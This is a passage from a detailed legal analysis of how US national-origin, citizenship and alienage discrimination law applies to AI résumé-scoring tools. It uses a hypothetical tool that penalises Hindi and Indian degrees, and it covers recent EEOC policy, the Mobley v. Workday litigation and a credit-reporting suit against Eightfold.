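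Losing the Part 1606 guidelines would not change Title VII itself. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges that under Title VII the agency can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Part 1606 has therefore always been the agency's interpretation of the statute, which judges may or may not find persuasive. The 2016 guidance, which has a similar definition, was still in effect when Proskauer wrote about it in December 2025.

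### Why citizenship is different

Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied for a seamstress job at Farah Manufacturing in 1969. The company turned her down because it did not hire noncitizens. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled for the company. The Court held that national origin means the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came, and that a rule about citizenship is different from a rule about national origin.

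The facts supported that distinction. People of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96% of Farah's employees in San Antonio, and the person hired instead of Espinoza had a Spanish surname. Farah was evidently willing to hire people of Espinoza's national origin if they were US citizens.

The Court left an exception for citizenship rules that have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin, and the EEOC guidelines repeat it. The clearest case is a citizenship rule used to hide national-origin discrimination. For example, if the New York company rejected Indian citizens for lacking US citizenship but waived the rule for Canadians, the rule would effectively ban Indians.

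"Effect" is harder to apply. Any rule against noncitizens excludes more people born abroad than people born in the US, but that was not enough for Espinoza to win. A claimant therefore needs more specific evidence, such as that the rule mainly excludes people of one national origin and serves no real need of the job.

In *Espinoza*, the Court also said that Title VII protects noncitizens from discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. An employer's preference for citizens does not by itself give an Indian citizen on a work visa a Title VII claim. But if a hiring tool lowers her score for listing Hindi, her visa does not stop her from suing over that.

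### Ancestry and alienage under section 1981

Section 1981 began as part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which Congress passed to protect people freed from slavery. It gives all persons within US jurisdiction the same right as white citizens to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts. The statute has no minimum number of employees, so it covers employers too small for Title VII.

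The Supreme Court reads Section 1981 more broadly than its wording, which suggests race in the modern sense. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), a professor born in Iraq, by then a US citizen, said a college had denied him tenure because he was an Arab. The college answered that Arabs are white. The Court noted that nineteenth-century dictionaries and encyclopedias treated Germans, Greeks and Arabs as races, and held that the statute covers intentional discrimination because of "ancestry or ethnic characteristics".

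The Court distinguished ancestry from place of origin. Al-Khazraji could win if the college had rejected him for being born an Arab, but not if its only reason was that he came from Iraq. Justice Brennan agreed with the result but doubted that the distinction was clear, since the two usually go together.

In the New York case, the distinction between ancestry and place of origin could decide a claim. An applicant born in New Jersey to Indian parents, and deliberately marked down for her Hindi, could argue that the reason was her ancestry, since she has never lived in India. By contrast, a tool that discounts every degree from Bangalore, including one held by an Irish American who studied there, seems to penalize a place. Both applicants would also have to prove intentional discrimination, because section 1981 has no disparate-impact theory. That would be hard if the tool had learned a correlation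 that nobody noticed.

Some courts also apply section 1981 to discrimination based on alienage, the status of being a noncitizen. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that a private employer or union can violate the statute by discriminating against noncitizens. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had held the opposite in 1987, before Congress amended the statute to expressly cover private discrimination.

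The New York rule can apply to a hiring filter that looks routine. In *Juarez v. Northwestern Mutual* (2014), a man with a work permit under Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) challenged a policy of hiring only citizens and permanent residents. A federal court in Manhattan let his section 1981 claim proceed, even though the policy allowed some noncitizens to be hired. An application form that accepts only "citizen" or "green card" as an answer would raise the same issue. Asking whether the applicant will need sponsorship is safer, because that question would not have excluded Juarez, who could have answered no.

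In *Rajaram v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held by two votes to one that section 1981 also prohibits discrimination against US citizens. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalized citizen, alleged that Meta had refused to hire him because it preferred lower-paid workers on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The majority reasoned that if visa holders have a better chance of a contract than citizens do, "all persons" no longer have the same right. The dissenting judge replied that the statute guarantees only the rights white citizens enjoy, and that a preference for visa holders disadvantages white citizens as much as it disadvantaged Rajaram.

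The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether Meta had done what Rajaram alleged. It conflicts with an older Fifth Circuit decision and does not bind courts in New York. Still, it shows why a claimant may prefer section 1981 to Title VII here. A citizen born in India who lost the job to an Indian visa holder would have trouble showing that national origin was the reason.

### Citizenship status under section 1324b

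Congress passed section 1324b along with the first federal penalties for employing people without work authorization, out of concern that employers afraid of the penalties would avoid anyone who looked or sounded foreign. The section applies to employers with four or more employees. Its separate ban on national origin discrimination covers those with 4 to 14 employees, which are too small to be covered by Title VII.

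The citizenship-status rule protects only US citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees, people granted asylum and a few smaller categories. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible. The rule does not protect people on H-1B or student visas, so an employer can generally refuse to sponsor a visa without breaking section 1324b, and the sponsorship question on the form is usually lawful under that section.

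A filter can create legal problems when it excludes more people than the employer's reason for it requires. Companies that handle controlled military technology often advertise for US citizens only, but the export rules they cite also treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as "US persons". Unless another law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, a citizens-only filter excludes people whom section 1324b protects.

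Section 1324b allows an employer to prefer a citizen over a noncitizen if the two are equally qualified. A scoring tool can easily go beyond this tie-break. If it adds five points for US citizenship, a citizen with 76 overtakes a permanent resident with 80, although the permanent resident had the higher score before the addition. The exception applies only to section 1324b and doesn't necessarily protect the employer from an alienage claim under section 1981.

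Section 1324b requires intent but not hostility. Justice Department regulations issued in 2016 define discrimination as intentionally treating a person differently because of citizenship status or national origin, whatever the explanation. An employer that sets an application form to reject refugees intends that result, even if its only aim is to save paperwork. A claim would be much harder to bring if a language model gave lower scores to résumés mentioning asylum without being instructed to.

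The statute also protects US citizens. In 2021 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay up to $14.25 million to settle Justice Department claims that it had reserved certain jobs for temporary visa holders. According to the department, the company left these jobs off its careers website and required applications by post. An employer may therefore violate the statute through how it advertises jobs and accepts applications, before any scoring tool processes them.

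### Language, accent and foreign education

Courts do not always accept that a complaint about language is about national origin. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), the Fifth Circuit upheld the firing of a bilingual salesman who had broken his employer's rule by speaking Spanish at work, partly because he could have chosen English. That reasoning does not apply well to a résumé. An applicant who lists "Hindi (native)" is disclosing the language she grew up speaking, not choosing to speak it at work. She can't change her native language, and an employer can infer a good deal from it about where her family came from.

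The legal test for accent is clearer and comes from *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989). Manuel Fragante, who had emigrated from the Philippines, scored highest of 721 people on the written exam for a clerk's job at Honolulu's motor vehicle office. The clerk would spend much of the day answering questions from members of the public, who were often annoyed. Two interviewers found Fragante hard to understand, and he did not get the job.

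The Ninth Circuit ruled for the city. It held that an employer may count an accent against someone only when the accent "interferes materially with job performance". It also told trial courts to look very closely at such decisions, because an employer can easily use accent to disguise national origin discrimination.

Whether an employer can lawfully act on an applicant's or employee's accent depends heavily on the job's duties. In *Carino v. University of Oklahoma* (1984), the university had demoted the Filipino supervisor of a dental laboratory, partly because of his accent. The Tenth Circuit ruled for him because his accent did not interfere with running a laboratory. Similarly, an employer can require the level of English the job needs. Under its guidelines, the EEOC will investigate both fluency requirements and rejections for a foreign accent as possible disparate treatment and disparate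 impact.

Suppose the New York company adds an AI interview that scores every applicant's "communication" from 1 to 5 and rejects anyone below 3. Its software testers need to write clear bug reports and explain faults to programmers. An applicant from Chennai scores 2.5. To meet the *Fragante* test, the company would have to connect that score to those tasks, and a general communication score provides little evidence of a connection.

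The mark may not measure how well an applicant would communicate at work. The ratings that Rao and colleagues collected included "storytelling" and "positive impression". The Indian transcripts scored lower on both, but neither rating measures whether a co-worker would understand a bug report. Speech recognition software may also transcribe "regression test" as "aggression test" when the programmers the applicant would work with might have no trouble understanding her.

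The employer also needs a reason for the cut-off score. Even a good measure of clear speech would not show that a tester needs a 3 rather than a 2. Using the same cut-off for testers and sales staff would suggest that nobody had considered the duties of either job.

Fragante's interview was short, and his interviewers had no agreed measure of how understandable a clerk must be. A model at least applies the same procedure to everyone. A company could also check the model's scores against the judgment of people who do the job, for example by asking programmers to listen to recorded explanations of faults and say what they understood. If the scores tracked the programmers' comprehension, and did so equally well for applicants with different accents, the company would have a respectable argument. Without such a check, a general communication score probably doesn't meet the standard.

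"Native-level English" has a similar weakness, since it describes how someone acquired a language more than what they can do with it. Customer preference, managers' preference and general morale are not normally legitimate business reasons for a language rule under Title VII, as Ogletree Deakins explains in discussing English-only rules.

The rule on foreign education is closer to the New York facts. Under the EEOC guidelines, a training or education requirement may discriminate by national origin if it denies someone a job because of their foreign training. The same is true of a requirement that applicants be trained abroad. An employer may still ask whether a degree covers what the job requires, so a lower mark would be legitimate if the Bangalore course included no programming.

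A scoring model may never make that comparison. If it gives the degree less credit because the college's name is unfamiliar or a parser misread the grade, nobody has judged the applicant's education. A preference for well-known universities is easier to defend, but it can still disproportionately exclude people educated abroad, and the employer would then have to show that a university's prestige matters for testing software.

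### Enforcement against preferences for foreign workers

Since 2025 the EEOC has concentrated instead on bias against American workers. Andrea Lucas, who heads the agency, announced in February 2025 that it would protect them from "anti-American bias". That month LeoPalace, a resort in Guam, agreed to pay more than $1.4 million to settle the agency's claim that it had given Japanese employees better pay and benefits than others, including Americans.

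In November 2025 the agency published a one-page document, "Discrimination Against American Workers Is Against the Law". It defines national origin discrimination to include treating people "unfavorably or favorably" because of their country, ethnicity or accent, according to Paretti and Asghar, two lawyers at the firm Littler. Manatt's *EEOC Focuses on National Origin Discrimination Against Americans* reports that one of the document's examples of an unlawful job advert is "H-1B preferred". The document also rejects the common excuses of cheaper labour, customer preference and the belief that workers from some countries are more productive, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

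The document was part of Project Firewall, a Labor Department campaign to enforce the H-1B rules, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *EEOC updates agency materials on national origin discrimination*. The EEOC's new web page also explains how to report visa fraud to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Warns Employers of Anti-American Bias in New Guidance* (2025). A complaint about one hiring decision could therefore lead to questions about an employer's whole visa program.

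On June 4, 2026, Lucas replaced the agency's enforcement plan, effective immediately. Cooley's *EEOC Issues New National Enforcement Plan* (2026) lists protection from anti-American national origin discrimination among the chair's priorities. The new plan also rules out agency lawsuits based on disparate impact, a change that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers particularly significant for AI and other selection tools. In September, Lucas appeared in a video asking workers to contact the agency if, for example, their employer had preferred people of one foreign origin to serve customers of the same background.

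In an EEOC statement, Lucas called the bias "a large-scale problem in multiple industries nationwide". This can't be confirmed from the agency's published totals, because they combine complaints from people of every origin. The EEOC received 7,856 charges of national origin discrimination in fiscal year 2025, or 8.9% of all charges, according to Ogletree Deakins.

The agency's position is also in tension with *Espinoza*. According to a summary by the advisory firm AGH (2026), the new plan targets practices that favour foreign workers by "citizenship, immigration status, or national origin", but only national origin is a Title VII ground. An employer that prefers H-1B holders because they find it hard to change jobs is selecting by visa status. To establish national origin discrimination, the agency would need to show that the visa is a proxy for a country. Most H-1B approvals go to people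 born in India, which gives this argument some support. But such a disproportion is ordinarily evidence of disparate impact, and the agency has said it will no longer sue on that theory, so it would have to prove that the employer intended to favour Indians. Section 1324b, which the Justice Department enforces, fits a simple visa preference much better.

A hiring tool could produce such a preference if someone wrote "H-1B transfer" into the prompt as a desirable feature, which would be strong evidence of intent. It could also do so if a vendor trained the model on a company's past hires, many of whom studied in India, and the model learned to reward Indian colleges. This would be the reverse of the New York problem, and Title VII applies to both in the same way.

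Under current policy, the agency is more likely to bring a case over the prompt than over the trained model. Private plaintiffs can sue over either. Troutman Pepper Locke advises employers to review job postings, recruiting channels and selection criteria for wording that suggests a preference for visa holders or permanent residents. An AI tool's prompt and filter settings also belong on that list.

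If the job is testing a Hindi-language app, the tool can still give credit for Hindi, but an American who learned it at college should get the same credit as an equally fluent person from Delhi. Preferring people from India because the customers are Indian is the kind of practice Lucas described in the video.

### Jobs and applicants outside the US

Title VII coverage depends more on where the job is and the applicant's citizenship than on where the software runs. The statute protects applicants for US jobs whatever their citizenship, but for jobs abroad it protects only US citizens, and only when the employer is American or controlled by an American company. Congress added the protection for jobs abroad in 1991, after the Supreme Court held that Title VII did not apply overseas. Control depends on common ownership and management, how interrelated the operations are, and who runs labor relations.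 An employer need not comply if doing so would break the law of the foreign country where the person works.

If the New York company is American, Title VII protects a US citizen who applies to its Berlin office, but not the Polish and Turkish applicants there, even if the model that scores them runs on a server in Virginia. It also doesn't protect an Indian citizen who would work remotely for the New York team from Bangalore, because that job is in India.

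Title VII's protection is less certain for people who apply for US jobs from abroad. In *Reyes-Gaona v. North Carolina Growers Association* (2001), the Fourth Circuit rejected an age discrimination claim by a Mexican who had applied from Mexico for farm work in North Carolina. The age statute resembles Title VII on this point, but the decision does not bind courts in New York. An Indian engineer who applies from Bangalore for the New York job would probably face the same objection, and a separate difficulty because she does not yet have permission to work in the US.

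Section 1981 protects "persons within the jurisdiction of the United States". In *Ofori-Tenkorang v. American International Group* (2006), the Second Circuit held that an employee could not use it to challenge discrimination he experienced while working in South Africa. Unlike Title VII, Section 1981 has no special provision for US citizens who work abroad. Section 1324b concerns hiring for work in the US.

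### The New York applicants by ground

The New York group of 200 included people in quite different legal positions, although the tool may have marked them down for the same words. The table assumes that the company is large enough for Title VII to apply and that the applicants are in the US. Its last three rows add a visa question or a visa preference that was not in the original facts.

| Applicant and event | Ground | Statute | Available theory |
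|---|---|---|---|
| Born in New Jersey to Indian parents; loses marks for "Hindi (native)" | National origin and ancestry | Title VII; section 1981 | Disparate treatment or disparate impact under Title VII; intent only under section 1981 |
| Indian citizen on a visa; loses marks for Hindi or an Indian degree | National origin and ancestry | Title VII; section 1981 | The same; the visa does not remove the claim |
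| US citizen with no Indian ancestry; loses marks for a Bangalore degree | Perceived national origin, through foreign education | Title VII | Disparate treatment if the degree was taken as a sign of Indian origin; disparate impact doubtful, as the applicant is not of Indian origin |
| Indian citizen who needs a visa; a form rejects everyone who needs sponsorship | Citizenship status and alienage | Generally none under section 1324b; section 1981 arguable | Intent under section 1981; Title VII only if the rule is a cover for national origin |
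| Refugee with an Indian degree; a form accepts only citizens and permanent residents | Citizenship status and alienage | Section 1324b; section 1981 | Intent, which the choice of filter helps to prove |
| US citizen with neither Hindi nor an Indian degree; the company tells the tool to favour H-1B holders | Citizenship status, possibly national origin | Section 1324b; section 1981 if New York courts follow *Rajaram*; possibly Title VII | Intent under the first two; Title VII if the visa stands in for a country of origin |

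## US law: proving a claim, and who is liable

Most of the New York applicants have legal grounds to sue but lack evidence, because the marks came from a model that neither they nor the company can inspect. Disparate impact helps because a claimant can start from the tool's effects, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court read this theory into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma and a test score for jobs that depended on neither. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

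Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an applicant must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works equally well and does less harm.

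Before suing, the applicant has to file a charge with the EEOC, within 300 days in New York. That is a tight limit for someone who received a two-line rejection and does not know that a model scored her. If she wins on disparate impact, she can recover back pay and obtain an order changing the practice, but compensatory and punitive damages require proof of intent.

### Naming the practice

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. A federal court in California dismissed the first version of his lawsuit in January 2024. His own rejections did not show a broad disparity, and the judge could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", according to JD Supra's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*.

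The New York applicants would have the same trouble, because a parser, a prompt, a model, a cut-off and a recruiter all come between the résumé and the interview, and an applicant sees none of them. Title VII has an exception that might help. If the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

A language model is a good candidate for that exception, since nobody can point to the part of it that handles the word "Hindi". The employer would reply that the rest of the pipeline is easy to separate, because its engineers could run the parser alone, rewrite the prompt or move the cut-off, and see what changes. Both points seem right. A careful complaint would therefore probably name the model's score and the cut-off together as the practice, since a score of 74 harms an applicant only if the cut-off is higher, such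 as 78.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer can't excuse a discriminatory screen at the start of the hiring process by treating the affected group favourably later, even if the final result is balanced.

### Counting the right people

Courts usually ask how likely it is that a gap arose by chance, and many look for a difference of about two standard deviations, which chance would produce roughly 5% of the time. The New York gap, 20% against 30%, is 2.7 standard deviations. However, the 200 applicants in the lower group share a signal on their résumés, not necessarily a national origin, which is what Title VII protects.

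Suppose that 170 of the 200 have Indian origins and 30 don't. Suppose also that 80 of the other 600 have Indian parents but list neither Hindi nor an Indian degree. If everyone advances at the rate of their original group, the count by origin looks like this:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian origin | 250 | 58 | 23.2% |
| Everyone else | 550 | 162 | 29.5% |

The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79 and the gap shrinks to 1.8 standard deviations, below the usual threshold, although the tool's treatment of each applicant has not changed. The figures change because the 80 applicants whose origin the model could not detect dilute the results for those whose origin it could.

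A claimant could define the group more narrowly, as people of Indian origin whose résumés show it, but the employer would object that she had chosen the group to fit the result. A matched-résumé test would strengthen her case on causation. It would not show how many real applicants lost an interview, so she would also want data on those applicants.

She also has to get the data. Employers seldom record national origin, and the racial category "Asian", which they do record, combines people of Indian and Chinese origin. If a model favours one group and marks down the other, as in the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, the average for Asian applicants could show no disparity.

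A vendor may not have to hand over its bias-testing data. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held in Mobley's case that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning such tests in a public fact sheet.

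Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed the customers, some had told them to ask Workday for the data.

The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports on the demographics of its own workforce, because Workday uses its own tools to hire. The EEOC has since proposed to stop collecting such reports from employers, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). A national-origin claimant would lose less than others from this change, because the reports cover race, ethnicity and sex but not the country an employee's family came from.

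### Job-relatedness and the seven lost points

If the applicant gets this far, the employer has to justify the practice. The federal selection guidelines of 1978 describe three ways to do this, which they call validation. An employer can show that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. It can show that scores correlate with later performance. Or it can show that the procedure measures a trait required for the job.

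Correlation is the natural choice for a model that scores résumés out of 100. The company would compare the scores of the testers it hired with their supervisors' ratings a year later. But nobody has rated the people it rejected, so the study would cover only the top of the scale. The vendor may also have replaced the model by then.

Even a good correlation between marks and performance might do little to settle the claim. Suppose the marks predict performance well because the model rewards testing experience. A seven-point deduction for "Hindi (native)" could be unrelated to performance and still barely affect the overall correlation. The applicant would argue that the deduction needs its own justification. The employer would argue that the practice is the score as a whole, and that the score predicts performance. What the employer has to defend therefore depends largely on how the claimant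 described the practice at the start.

### An alternative that works as well

AI tools should make the last step easier than it was with paper tests. The obvious alternative is to use the same tool with the language line removed for jobs that don't need the language. Another is to use a different model, since the models Keita and colleagues tested differed widely on the same résumés.

But the claimant must prove that the alternative is equally effective, which means running both versions on the same applicants, and the vendor controls the model. The statute also refers to an employer that "refuses" to adopt the alternative. An employer can hardly refuse an alternative it doesn't know about, so a claimant is in a stronger position if they proposed a specific one in writing and the employer rejected it.

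### Proving intent when a model did the scoring

Claimants who prove intentional discrimination can win larger awards. Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at a combined $300,000 per claimant for the biggest employers, while section 1981 has no cap.

Discrimination is easy to prove when it is a written instruction, such as a prompt telling the model to prefer people born in the US. The company has then discriminated openly, and a benign reason is not a defense. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court struck down a battery maker's rule keeping fertile women out of jobs with lead exposure, although the company said it wanted to protect their future children.

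An employer also cannot justify discrimination by showing that a generalization about a group is statistically accurate. Los Angeles required its female employees to pay more into the pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the average but ruled against the city because Title VII protects individuals, and many women die young. A vendor might find that people who list Hindi tend to leave their jobs sooner. If a claimant could show that Hindi was a proxy for national origin, she would have a good argument that the pattern's accuracy is no defense.

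Usually the bias comes from a pattern the model learned in training, not from an instruction. In those cases, the claimant's most useful precedent is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned gay and transgender employees. The Court explained causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, which is essentially what a matched-résumé test does. If an applicant scores 74 with the Hindi line on their résumé and 81 without it, and the cut-off is 78, they lost the interview because of that line.

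An applicant whose mark fell from 67 to 60 would have been rejected anyway. Her claim under section 1981 fails because the Supreme Court held in *Comcast* (2020) that the protected ground must have decided the outcome. Title VII requires only that the protected ground was a motivating factor, but she would get no damages if the company proved it would have rejected her regardless.

Disparate treatment requires intent as well as causation. In *Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that courts also apply to employment, the Supreme Court distinguished acting because of an effect on a group from acting in spite of it. It is unsettled whether a model's reliance on an origin signal can itself count as the employer's intent. A model has no motives, and the recruiter who trusted its scores may never have noticed the line about Hindi.

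The company's knowledge will therefore matter a great deal. If it received a matched-résumé test in March showing the seven-point deduction and was still using the same settings in December, it at least tolerated the result. A jury that read the emails explaining why might infer that the company intended it. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason not to test, since a company that never tested would have no such emails.

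### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The disparate-impact rules also face opposition from within the government. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered a request from the EEOC's chair with *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion argues that the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race and from pressing private employers to do so. Nearly every way of choosing among applicants produces uneven results for some group. An employer that could lose a lawsuit over uneven results alone has a reason to even them out by race, so on this argument the law compels the discrimination it is meant to prevent.

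The Office read the 1991 provisions as a way to detect hidden intent and narrowed each step of a claim to match, but it did not conclude that the provisions must be discarded. Selection procedures would be presumed job related, and only one with no plausible connection to the job could create liability. A claimant would have to show, from the complaint onward, that the specific practice caused the disparity, and prove that her alternative was just as effective, taking its cost into account. Any reasonable doubt about the alternative's effectiveness would favour the employer.

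The opinion is weakest on the first of these changes. Title VII puts the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer, and Congress put it there in 1991 to overturn a Supreme Court decision that had placed it on the employee. A presumption in the employer's favour largely undoes that. The Office has a stronger argument when it cites *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case in which the Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Court narrowed a voting-rights provision in much the way the Office would narrow Title VII.

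The opinion is almost entirely about race and has no separate analysis of national origin, but its logic would probably apply there too. The Office set age discrimination aside because age is not a "suspect class" (a classification that courts examine with special suspicion), but national origin is. The 1991 provisions also use the same words for every ground, so a court that adopted the narrow reading of "business necessity" for race would have trouble keeping the ordinary reading for national origin.

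The factual premise fits national origin less well, because an employer can't easily balance its hiring by a characteristic it doesn't record. If the language line is the cause, the remedy for the New York tool is to stop deducting points for Hindi, which doesn't require giving anyone a preference.

A good matched-résumé test might satisfy even the Office's version of the law. It isolates the cause and points to an alternative that costs very little, which is the same tool without the deduction. Taking points off for a language the job doesn't involve also looks like a clear example of an arbitrary barrier. But the employer would again describe the practice more broadly, as comparing résumés with a job description, which is plainly related to the job.

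The Office did not rule out statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, which helps the EEOC in its campaign on behalf of American workers. It also concluded that disparate impact law protects majority groups on the same terms as minorities.

### The reply, and what the EEOC has done since

On July 1 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) sets out their arguments. They say Title VII has never covered only motives, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Office relied on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which no other justice joined, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts. They also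 say the Office offered no evidence that employers respond to the law by hiring according to race.

They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check what automated systems do, and they fear that a presumption of job-relatedness would let employers use unvalidated tools. Their concern seems right, because under the Office's reading, an employer that knew nothing about how its model scored people could rely on the presumption, and the applicant would have to find out how the model worked.

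Executive agencies normally treat the Office's opinions as binding, but courts, private plaintiffs and states don't have to. An employer can't safely rely on this one either, because Title VII protects good-faith reliance on a written interpretation by the EEOC itself, not on an opinion from the Justice Department. No ruling in Mobley's case since June has depended on the opinion. His Title VII race claim, which rests entirely on disparate impact, was still going ahead when the judge ruled on other matters on June 22.

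The EEOC has acted on the opinion's conclusions. It rescinded its affirmative-action guidelines on July 6, according to Ogletree Deakins. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency voted in October to withdraw its guidance on criminal records.

The agency is also moving to rescind the 1978 selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. By late October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines remain in force until a final rule takes effect. According to the agency's summary, quoted by National Law Review, the change would not affect how other agencies apply them, but the federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed them from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion.

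Employers should still keep applicant records. On June 24, two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork renewed its approval of the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The planned rescission covers only the interpretive parts of the guidelines, and the decades of court decisions that cite them will remain.

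### When the vendor answers: *Mobley v. Workday*

The company that hires is responsible for its own selection process, even if another company built the software. Mobley sued only the vendor. After the court dismissed his complaint, he filed a new one, and the EEOC, then under different leadership, submitted a brief supporting him (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026).

Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on July 12, 2024. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and she held that a vendor can be such an agent when employers hand over a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) notes that Mobley submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour, which suggested that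 no human had made the decision.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it don't know this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would then be liable unless the vendor was. The same reasoning would apply to a tool that screened out everyone who attended an Indian college.

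She rejected another theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds candidates for employers. She also distinguished software that participates in the decision from software that only applies the employer's criteria. Under that distinction, the vendor of the New York tool is only applying the company's rule if the company sets a form to reject everyone who needs a visa, but it looks much more like an agent when its model deducts seven points for Hindi.

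The ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable, and it doesn't bind other courts. Lin relied partly on *Spirt* (1982), a Second Circuit decision about a pension administrator, so New York claimants can cite a decision from their own circuit.

Later rulings have mostly gone against Workday. On March 6, 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination act (HR Dive, 2026). On June 22, she allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that, under the state supreme court's decision in *Raines* (2023), a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether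 or not its customer is liable. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The June ruling could help applicants outside California. If the vendor of the New York tool ran it from San Jose, a rejected applicant in Queens might be able to sue the vendor under California's act, which explicitly protects language and accent.

The case has never included a national origin claim. The claims now concern race, sex, age and disability, and the race claims are about Black applicants. One plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, tried to add a claim that she was discriminated against as an Asian American. Lin dismissed it in June because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it, without deciding whether such a claim could succeed. The court also dismissed Mobley's original claims of intentional discrimination.

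The next dispute is whether applicants can sue together. On November 10 Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two different companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and left each customer to enable and configure them.

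That argument has force, because if every customer uses the tool differently, there may be no single practice to challenge. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027. If the plaintiffs lose, thousands of people would be left with individual claims worth little more than some back pay, and few lawyers would take one on alone.

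### The credit-reporting route: *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and another job applicant took a different approach when they sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in California in January 2026. Their claims don't require proof of discrimination. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources without their knowledge and ranks them by "likelihood of success". They argue that this would make its reports consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs background checks. They also rely on a similar California law.

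The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers more than credit. A consumer report can be any communication by a consumer reporting agency about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that helps an employer decide whether to hire. An employer that wants one must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights. The agency must use reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible, and must investigate if she disputes something in it.

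For an applicant with a foreign education, the right to see and correct the report might be more useful than a discrimination claim. If the parser had misread a German graduate's 1.3 as barely passing, she would find the mistake and could have it fixed, perhaps while the job was still open. In a Title VII case, she might learn of it two years later, if ever. A willful violation also carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, so the total can be large when thousands of applicants are affected.

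The suit against Eightfold depends on whether the vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information on people to supply reports to others. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it works with data that applicants or its customers provide. The suit was still under way when HR Dive described it in March.

The New York applicants would have a weaker case than Kistler. Their tool uses only the résumé and the job description, so the vendor could argue that it just supplies software the company uses to review applications it has received. But the statutory definition covers evaluating information as well as assembling it, and a score out of 100 is an evaluation. The theory also does not address a model that gets every fact right but still gives lower scores to résumés that list Hindi.

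### State and city law

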